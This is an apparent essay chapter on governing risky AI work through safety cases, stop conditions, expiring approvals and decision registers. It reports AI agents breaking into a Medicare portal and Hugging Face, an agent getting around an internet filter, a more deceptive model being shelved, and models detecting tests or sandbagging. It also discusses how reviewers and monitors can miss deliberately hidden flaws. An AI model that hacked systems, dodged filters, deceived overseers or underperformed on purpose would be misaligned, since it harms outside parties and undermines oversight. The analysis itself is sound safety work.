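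ISO/IEC 42001 can help with the routine. A company that follows it writes a policy for its use of AI, assigns responsibility for risks, assesses how each system could affect individuals and society, and reviews the results regularly. Six people can do this in a few pages without paying for a certificate. But the standard lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company could have its process certified and still sell a harmful chatbot.

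The procedure would probably let the company run a small trial for adults whose dead relatives had agreed, with a clinician watching and an ethics committee's approval. The general launch would wait for the results. The daughter who uploaded eleven years of messages would be refused, and she might reasonably be angry.

### The laboratory

The laboratory's research lead would also answer yes to nearly all the questions. The model can do research that earlier models could not, it would have permission to change training code overnight, and no rule limits its share of the work. The harm could be severe and hard to repair, so the default for this plan in the table is to wait.

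OpenAI's 2025 framework might produce a different answer. It rates a model High for self-improvement if the model is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer, and the only specific safeguard it calls for at that level is stronger security against theft. It requires a halt at Critical, which means either a research agent better than any human or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed, for example a new generation of models every four weeks. At that speed, the laboratory could have built three or four successors before it had measured several months of progress.

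In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI says developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". This is a clear default of waiting, but the laboratory's plan would not count as fully autonomous because people would still choose its goals.

The laboratory can do better by following Asilomar and dividing the plan. The model could suggest experiments immediately, because a researcher can ignore a bad suggestion. It could write training code if a person reads every line. Unattended overnight runs could begin once the laboratory has tested the closed environment against a model that is trying to get out. The laboratory would need evidence before it let unread code into the successor or let the model grade the results, because with both in place a flaw could go unnoticed by everyone. Dividing the plan also weakens the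 argument about rivals, since most of the time savings may come from the parts that can start now.

The research lead should not approve the plan, because she proposes it. The head of safety could approve it if she does not report to research and if only the board can overturn her refusal, giving its reasons in writing. The laboratory should also ask at least one outsider who can see the test results, because colleagues who have worked on the model for a year may have got used to its oddities. The approval should name the model and the successor it may work on, so that the team has to apply again for the next generation.

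## What evidence can support an approval when nothing comparable has been done

Before the laboratory uses code that nobody has read in its next model, its head of safety needs an argument for the plan's safety that she can evaluate. Three thousand tests that found no problems are not enough by themselves, because somebody still has to explain why the results show that this plan is safe. In several dangerous industries, engineers give that explanation in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

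### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the method for the most capable AI models and sketched a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. Reviewers of such a case start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the default is to wait.

The sketch begins with the claim that the model has a less than 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody could show this from a clean record, because by the rule of three it would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. The claim therefore has to rest mostly on argument.

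The case then describes the setting, including who can use the model and how an AI assistant passes suspicious activity to staff, and when the case expires. Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of better prompting and tools, plus further training that uses about a tenth as much computation as pre-training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

The arguments break the claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. In the sketch, the developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. Experts first decide which abilities a model would need, and staff then show that this model lacks them. The evidence includes test results, the experts' names and methods, reports by outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to its abilities.

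Engineers who specialise in safety cases often also list defeaters, which are reasons the conclusion could be wrong even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the experts may have overlooked an important ability, or the model may be able to do more than it showed in the tests.

Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer whose safety case relies on having followed its own frontier safety policy must also justify the policy, for example by explaining why a model below the policy's danger thresholds is safe enough to use.

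### What nuclear power and aviation could rely on

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Most industries still relied on design rules, such as a minimum thickness for a pipe. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not make firms think about the whole system. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992.

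A firm can use the method without a specific rule to follow, so it suits decisions that no law or expert body covers. But engineers in older industries can use numbers in the argument. Nuclear engineers know how often a type of pump or valve fails because thousands of them have been in service for years, and they can combine those rates to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened.

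Aviation regulators have used operating records to decide how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport. For decades, American rules mostly kept these planes within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. From 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration allowed two hours if that type of aircraft, with that type of engine, had no more than about five in-flight engine shutdowns per 100,000 hours. To allow three hours, it required a rate of no more than about two.

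In May 1995 the FAA approved the Boeing 777 to fly routes up to three hours from an airport on one engine, before the aircraft had carried any paying passengers. Boeing had flown about 1,000 test flights that imitated airline service. An operating record is therefore not strictly necessary for approval, but the 777 was a new version of a familiar machine. Its engineers knew why earlier engines had failed and could design against those causes, and they could expect the engines they tested to behave like the ones they sold.

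AI developers have much less evidence to rely on. A model has no standard parts with known failure rates, and staff cannot predict its behavior from its design. The model they tested in March may behave differently after more training in April.

### What a developer can argue

The simplest argument is that the system cannot cause the harm. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought developers could base safety cases for the models of the time on this argument. It stops working when a model gains the relevant ability. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. After that, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was incapable of a serious cyberattack.

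The tests behind the argument can also become less reliable as models become more capable. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, and its low score would then be weak evidence of what it can do.

A developer can argue instead that safeguards would prevent the harm. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketched a case that an AI agent working inside an AI company would not smuggle out secret data. In their sketch, a team builds a version of the agent that tries to do this in a copy of the real workplace, and staff measure how often it succeeds. The case depends on three claims: the team brought out the agent's full ability to smuggle out data, the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test, and the developer extrapolated cautiously from the test to real use.

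A more capable model could undermine all three of these claims. It becomes harder to build a version that attacks as well as the model could, and the model may find a route that the team never tried, as OpenAI's agents did within two days of the July repairs. Safeguards that held against one model therefore need testing again with the next.

Buhl and colleagues add the argument that a system could do the harm but will not. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Anthropic's 2025 policy called for something similar once a model was capable enough, an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. The argument that a system will not do harm is the hardest to support, because a well-behaved model and one that hides its intentions may give the same answers, and a more capable model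 is better at hiding them.

Developers can also argue that a comparable system has been safe. European railway rules allow this if the older system has a good record and people will use the new one in similar conditions. The argument takes little work and is often reasonable, but small differences between the systems can add up. In 2005 American regulators cleared a metal hip implant made by DePuy without requiring a clinical trial, because they judged it substantially equivalent to implants already on the market. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received it and an unusually large number had needed replacements.

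Even a small step from one AI model to the next can make the older one a poor comparison. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out only about a month after GPT-6 Astra but was more deceptive. A developer that had relied on the older model's record would have been wrong about the newer one.

Smaller trials can provide a better comparison, because the developer chooses what to compare. While its largest planned run was on hold in August 2026, OpenAI trained at a smaller scale to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. This evidence is useful if the behaviour changes gradually with scale, but it would not reveal a dangerous ability that appears only in the large run.

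Other people have sold simulations of the dead, so the chatbot company would probably want to argue by comparison too. Even if the founder has heard of no suicides among their customers, that is weak evidence of safety unless somebody kept track of them.

### OpenAI's guidelines and thresholds

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, how people make and review decisions, and investigations when a model misbehaves.

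OpenAI wants developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, and to check training data both by hand and with AI agents. According to The Indian Express, developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which work stops. The programs that grade a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide what it is doing. Staff should attack the closed environment to find its gaps, monitor runs as they happen, and keep records that nobody can alter.

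The guidelines do not cover a model's release or its use inside the company. If the laboratory followed them, it would have to document the successor's reinforcement learning run, but it would not have to justify letting the older model write the code for that run.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says each new level of capability brings complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. By November it referred to "our safety cases" as existing documents, though it is not clear how close they come to that level of rigour.

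In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi praised the list but doubted that doing everything on it would give a developer a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right for a safety case, because a blocked attempt shows both that the safeguard worked and that the model tried to misbehave.

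On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed common standards that would tie safety cases to agreed capability thresholds. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they also want limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and these limits could change as safeguards improve. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

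Thresholds need a measure that every laboratory can use. OpenAI suggests perplexity alongside other tests, and calls it its closest approximation of a model's IQ, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

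perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

For probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, this is the cube root of 64, or 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. A better model scores lower.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories would struggle to compare their perplexity figures and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious because a model could become much better at long tasks without crossing a threshold based mainly on perplexity. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot check them. Even so, a flawed shared measure may be better than none, since companies now choose their own thresholds.

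### The critique by Feakins, Habli and Morgan

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but not enough of the method. As they reconstruct the reasoning, AI developers should use safety cases because safety-critical industries use them successfully and the techniques can carry over to AI. If developers leave out most of those techniques, the success of other industries no longer supports the conclusion.

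Feakins and colleagues' main objection is to when AI safety cases are made. In engineering, people start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until they retire it. Much of the work on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of release, when the developer argues that the model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, not because test planes stay in the air. For an AI model, such choices would include the training methods and whether to build a design whose reasoning people cannot follow.

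They also criticise proposals to write separate cases for separate stages, such as pre-training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The same objection applies to OpenAI's September guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning. In October, the AI Security Institute wrote that risks now emerge during development, which is another reason to start early.

The objection about timing applies to the laboratory's plan. If the case began with the finished successor, the older model would already have written most of the successor's code. Testers would be looking for a flaw without knowing where it might be, whereas the laboratory could have reviewed the code as the model wrote it.

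The comparison with engines is limited because nobody understands how training choices affect a model's behaviour nearly as well as engineers understand why a stronger blade survives a bird strike. A record of good design choices is evidence that an engine is safe, but a laboratory could document ten years of careful decisions and still have a scheming model. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must be about outcomes, and that requirement seems indispensable for AI. Records of how staff built the model can help explain a test result, but they cannot replace it.

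Feakins and colleagues also found a published case that supported a claim of "no risk" from new cyberattacks directly with test results, without an argument linking the two. The omission matters because that argument would have had to explain why the tests would have revealed the danger.

### When a firm argues its own case

Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm what they already believe. In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently finished preparing its safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review of the accident, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork and left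 many dangers unresolved. Other industries rely on a good operating record as evidence, but here it had made the people preparing the case less careful.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance. They say there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners think it does. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a properly written case consists largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development. Their answer describes how firms ought to write safety cases, but Greenblatt is worried about what firms will do under commercial pressure.

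One remedy is to assign somebody to look for faults in the safety case. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without checking it properly. Outside reviewers therefore need enough time and access, and a reason to find faults.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company testing four claims about subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that staff could detect the reasoning behind it. Splitting the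 question into separate claims makes the reviewers' work easier to check. But the claims depend on one another, because the lack of observed attempts would mean much less if staff could not detect the reasoning.

OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

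Another remedy is to put doubts in writing. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents and pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed before it starts and explain why. People also have to feel safe expressing doubts. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak, for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were connected to their safety concerns, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but colleagues may become more cautious about speaking up either way.

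Time matters too. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also left the company, and wrote that its sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

Neither outsiders nor dissenters will think of everything, so a case also needs a reserve for dangers that nobody has listed. OpenAI's guidelines include a check on whether the account of remaining risks is complete, but Mowshowitz worries about any approach that relies on listing risks. In the fault-tree experiments, people who saw an incomplete list gave far too little weight to whatever was missing, which supports his concern.

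A firm can base the reserve for unlisted dangers on its own history. Suppose a quarter of last year's serious incidents were of kinds missing from every earlier case. The listed dangers make up three quarters of the total, so an estimate of 0.3 per cent for them becomes 0.4 per cent overall. For a more capable model, the share of surprises may be larger, and the reserve should be too.

### A model case for the laboratory

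The table sets out a short safety case for letting the laboratory's new model research its successor. The figures are invented. The claim is based on the earlier estimate that the plan stops being worthwhile once the chance of a serious hidden flaw reaches 1 in 200.

| Part | What the laboratory would write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the model passes a serious flaw to its successor through a danger listed here, and that nobody finds it in time, is below 1 in 400. |
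| Setting | One named model and one named successor. The model proposes experiments, writes training code and runs it overnight in a closed environment. It does not grade its own results. The case lapses if anyone trains the model further or gives it new access. |
| What the laboratory does not argue | That the model is unable to cause the harm. It writes code well enough to do so. |
| How often the model introduces a serious flaw | At most 1 project in 20. Evidence: smaller trials and staff judgement. |
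| How often review misses one | At most 3 times in 100. An older model screens every change, and staff read whatever it flags plus a random sample. Evidence: staff secretly planted 300 flaws, and the review found 291. |
| **Weakest step** | Review works equally well on flaws that the model hides on purpose. Evidence: staff have seen no such intention in the model's written reasoning. |
| Result | 1/20 × 3/100 = 1 in 667, which is below 1 in 400. |
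| Comparison | The previous model did part of this work while people read every line, and they found no serious flaw in the result. This is supporting evidence only, because the new model is more capable. |
| Known ways the case could fail | The model behaves better when it recognises a test. Reviewers tire as the amount of code grows. A flaw has no visible effect until the successor is much larger. |
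| Written doubt | From a researcher outside the team: "Our own staff planted the flaws, so they planted the kinds they know how to find." |
| Reserve | Another 1 in 400 for dangers that nobody has listed. |

The calculation is only as reliable as its weakest step. If review caught only half of the flaws the model had hidden, the same multiplication would give 1 in 40, ten times the limit in the claim. The planted flaws provide hardly any evidence about how many hidden flaws review would catch, because nobody planted them with a capable model's skill at deceiving reviewers.

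Models' written reasoning is also likely to provide weaker evidence with each generation. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that Pachocki acknowledged in early September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A laboratory that reused this case for its next model might therefore have less evidence for the step that needs it most.

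The head of safety could refuse the plan and approve a smaller one in which a person reads every line. Review would still be the weak step, since people can also miss a well-hidden flaw, but the case would rely less on another model to spot it. She could also follow Korbak and colleagues and ask an outside team to build a version of the model that hides flaws on purpose, then see how many the reviewers catch. This would measure how well the reviewers do, though only on the kinds of flaws the outside team managed to produce.

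## How to limit and stop work after it is approved

Suppose the head of safety approves the smaller plan, in which a person reads every line of the model's code. Her evidence comes from short tests, but the work will last months, so she will learn much of what matters after she approves it. Her approval therefore needs limits, and someone needs a way to stop the work.

In the 1980s doctors prescribed many American heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats seemed to cause sudden death. Researchers then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. By the spring of 1989, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs had died, against 22 of the 725 on the placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, so the mistake became clear only when researchers counted deaths among patients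 using them and compared the total with a placebo group.

### Starting small

A small first exposure limits the harm only if people wait long enough to see the result. In March 2006 researchers in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, about ten minutes apart. All six had received it before anyone recognised the danger, and they all suffered organ failure but survived. European guidelines now advise researchers to treat one volunteer first and then wait.

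The chatbot company's stages would have to be long for the same reason. If a customer's hardest day is the first anniversary of a death, a two-week trial will miss it, no matter how few people take part.

The laboratory can limit how many copies of the model run, how long they run unattended, and which code they may change. It should loosen one limit at a time so that it can tell which change caused a problem. It could also have the model work first on a small successor that the laboratory will study and then delete.

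### Deciding beforehand what ends the work

A stop condition is a finding, written down in advance, that halts the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. A written stop condition meets that objection because it specifies the finding that would halt the work.

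Choosing the finding involves a trade-off. Suppose the chatbot company tries its product on 40 recently bereaved adults. At the usual rate of one mourner in ten, about four would develop prolonged grief disorder even if the chatbot had no effect. She could stop the trial at the eighth case or at the sixth:

| Stop at | Chance of stopping if the chatbot has no effect | Chance of stopping if it doubles the risk |
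|---|---|---|
| 8 cases | 4 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 6 cases | 21 per cent | 84 per cent |

The higher limit would let a product that doubles the risk pass almost half the time. The lower one would stop one in five trials of a harmless product. I would choose the lower limit, because the company can repeat a trial but cannot undo an illness. The founder should choose before the trial starts, since after the seventh case she will have reasons to prefer a limit of eight. A suicide attempt should stop the trial at once, whatever the count.

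The events the laboratory fears are rare, so a single one should usually be enough to stop the work. The laboratory could stop if the model changes its own tests without being asked, tries to reach a system outside its closed environment, or introduces a flaw that looks deliberate. A rule like "stop if the model seems dangerous" would not work well, because people would have to argue about what it means while the model kept running.

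### A person who can halt the work

When a condition is met, someone has to act on it, and a formal right to do so may not be enough. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, company rules allowed any worker to stop a job that looked unsafe. On 20 April 2010 the crew got strange results from a pressure test, convinced themselves there was a harmless explanation and carried on. The well blew out that evening and 11 people died.

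OpenAI has since made stopping the default in some cases. Under the rules it described in August 2026, it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all use of Astra with tools. On 27 June, during the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack, staff could leave the test running without having to prove anything.

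The rule depends on accurate alerts. Suppose a monitor catches every real violation and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. If ten of a million sessions contain a violation, staff get about 1,010 alerts, of which ten are real. After a few weeks they may clear alerts out of habit, well within 30 minutes. OpenAI therefore has automated investigators examine suspicious activity before people see it. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored.

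The person who stops the work should not need permission, and nobody should punish her for a false alarm. Restarting should be harder, because if the research lead can restart a run as easily as the head of safety can stop it, the halt may soon be reversed.

### Approvals that run out

Conditions of approval can be broken unnoticed if nobody checks them, and an expiry date forces a check. For example, the European Union can approve a medicine on incomplete evidence, but the approval lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it and keep supplying data.

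In 2011, the United States approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on preliminary evidence and with no expiry date. Results reported in 2019 from a larger trial showed that it did not work, but the Food and Drug Administration did not withdraw the approval until April 2023, after a long dispute with the manufacturer. If the approval had had an expiry date, the manufacturer would have had to make a case for keeping the drug on sale, and the delay would have hurt only the manufacturer.

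The laboratory could set its software to end the model's permission to change training code automatically after 90 days unless the head of safety renews it. The chatbot company could do the same at the end of its trial, but it should not switch off a simulated parent overnight, so the approval should specify how the company will help customers say goodbye.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then hacked into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. There it retrieved public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that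 the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on reports in the *Guardian*, adds the date of Services Australia's first call.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 55 |
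| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email in its daily check | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber agency | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

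The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Albanese said much the same. But OpenAI knew by 12 August about a security hole in a government website that other attackers could have used, and the website's owner remained unaware of it for at least 29 days after that. Australian investigators also had to start from traces nearly three months old.

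Discovering the breach late may have done OpenAI more harm. The breach happened 23 days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. If somebody had noticed it in June, OpenAI would have known that its agents could break into an outsider's computers while doing ordinary research. OpenAI found it only after the Hugging Face attack, when it reviewed billions of past runs. It could do the review because it had kept the records, but nothing had alerted anyone to what they contained.

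OpenAI said it delayed further because it wanted to finish investigating and then give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny. Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). On 6 October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). He promised immediate notice in future, said OpenAI was reviewing tests back to November 2025, and supported mandatory reporting. By then the government was considering new regulation, and Information Age expects the case to help the government pass an AI safety law in 2027.

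No American frontier model law would clearly have required OpenAI to send the email. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the report goes to the state, not to the victim. The EU's data protection regulation is a better example to follow. A firm must report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, if possible, and may send the details later in stages. An AI company could adopt this rule for any unauthorised access. Because OpenAI's email in the Australian case went unread for a day and a half, the company should also contact a named person and get a reply.

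### What the 2026 pauses stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic also used broader limits in 2026. Each measure stopped only some work, though headlines usually called these measures "pauses."

| Measure | What stopped | What continued | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer; many Astra workloads, until they moved to secured systems | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI |
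| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Apparently work without tools, and weaker models | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, pre-training delay | Pre-training of the next frontier model, from November to January | Smaller-scale work, safety and security projects | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, release hold | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Anthropic |
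| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable | Safety, alignment and security research | Ends after 14 days |

OpenAI announced the August measures on 18 August, and Heath (2026) reported them the same day in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so outsiders apparently heard of it when it was ending or already over. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman wrote that the whole field would need shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

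OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run but did not specify how much. It started the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra six days later. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), which argues for outside limits, reports that about half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested. The researchers who tested it told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe. The pause had improved the computer systems around the model, which OpenAI could check, but had not established how the model would behave.

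It is also unclear who inside OpenAI made the decision. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that the company denied disbanding its Preparedness team and said that research leaders for each main danger report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. This reporting structure shows who advises, but not who could have kept the run on hold.

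The September pause had a clearer trigger. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused most other work that gave its strongest models tools. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, but there is no reliable public account of when it did. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman saying that the company also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, so at least some of these limits disrupted its work considerably.

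Anthropic delayed work without an incident of its own to respond to. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei said the company had put off pre-training by at least six weeks and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the extra time helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company had also pushed back full internal deployment of one frontier model. Scripps News adds that Anthropic was setting up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* notes that smaller-scale work will recover some of the lost time, but far from all.

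Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The objection is fair, but Tech Trenches itself points to a partial check. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. An internal log that an outside evaluator could inspect would be a better check, because it would also show what work went on during the delay.

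Rivals did not wait, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### From 14 days to a law

The 14-day wait comes closest to the laboratory's decision because it limits how a model may be used inside the company. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that it applies to each newly trained model that "advances the frontier". Amodei calls it an experiment and says the period may grow. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes other outlets' articles, adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

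Amodei is concerned about the feedback loop in which models help to build better successors. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Amodei thinks a model may soon be able to build its successor without people. A compulsory wait would slow each cycle and give people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one.

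If every model must wait w days before it helps build the next, a laboratory can complete at most 365/w such steps a year, even if training takes no time. That is 26 steps with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats a new generation every four weeks as a reason to halt. A 14-day wait would still allow that pace if training took two weeks or less.

The wait also has to be long enough for problems to appear. In OpenAI's systems, 36 days passed between the first stored file in April and the agents reaching the internet in late May. The comparison is rough because those agents were still in training, but a 14-day watch would have ended well before they reached the internet, which was the more alarming sign.

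*Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, accepts that people must keep control of how AI develops and supports laws to ensure it. It argues that the danger is specifically AI running the development of its successors with little or no human oversight, and that people in the field have long used AI to improve AI. A general wait would therefore delay a lot of ordinary, useful work. I find this persuasive for the laboratory's first step, in which a model suggests experiments and a person chooses among them. It is much weaker for code that nobody reads, because people are then only nominally in charge.

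Another objection is that companies could get around the rule. A company that builds a tool to make training more stable could call it safety work or capability work, and Anthropic decides for itself which it is. Amodei seems to have seen the problem in September, when he said that limits on using AI to improve AI might be easier to circumvent than assessments of how a model behaves, NDTV Profit reports. At the time he favoured checkpoints that would require evidence of particular safety properties before a model that had reached a set level of ability could go further.

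A checkpoint ends when the evidence is good enough, while a waiting period ends on a set date. Outsiders can check a date more easily, and a company under pressure cannot argue its way past it. But nobody learns anything from a two-month wait unless staff use it to run tests, so the proposal would work best if the law required both the wait and the tests. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that whoever holds such power over laboratories also needs watching, and worries that the largest companies would help write the rules. An agency that could extend the wait would have to give reasons, which a court could review.

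### A firm's own precedents

Until such a law exists, a firm's earlier decisions are its closest substitute. People will rely on those decisions whether or not anyone records them, but without a record they tend to remember the outcome ("we let the last model do this") and forget the reasons.

A register of decisions can be a simple document. Each entry records what someone asked to do, which facts mattered, what the approver decided and why, who disagreed, what limits apply and when the approval expires. It should also list the questions nobody could answer. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, expects companies' early safety rules to be rough and poorly justified. He similarly suggests that critics ask how often companies revise these rules, and whether the companies list open questions and eventually settle them.

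The reasons for a decision let a firm treat similar cases alike. Similarly, in English law, the reasoning necessary to reach an earlier decision binds a later court, so lawyers argue over whether a new case differs in a way that matters to that reasoning.

Suppose the chatbot company's register records two decisions. The company refused the woman who uploaded her mother's messages, because her mother had never agreed. It approved a trial for adults whose dead relatives had agreed, because a clinician would monitor it and adults can decide for themselves whether to take part.

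A man with a terminal illness now asks the company to prepare a chatbot of him for his wife and their 15-year-old son. He can give clearer consent than anyone in the trial. His wife's case is like the approved ones, so she can join. His consent doesn't change the son's case, because the age limit is there to protect the person who talks to the chatbot. The company should refuse the son for now and can give the father this reason.

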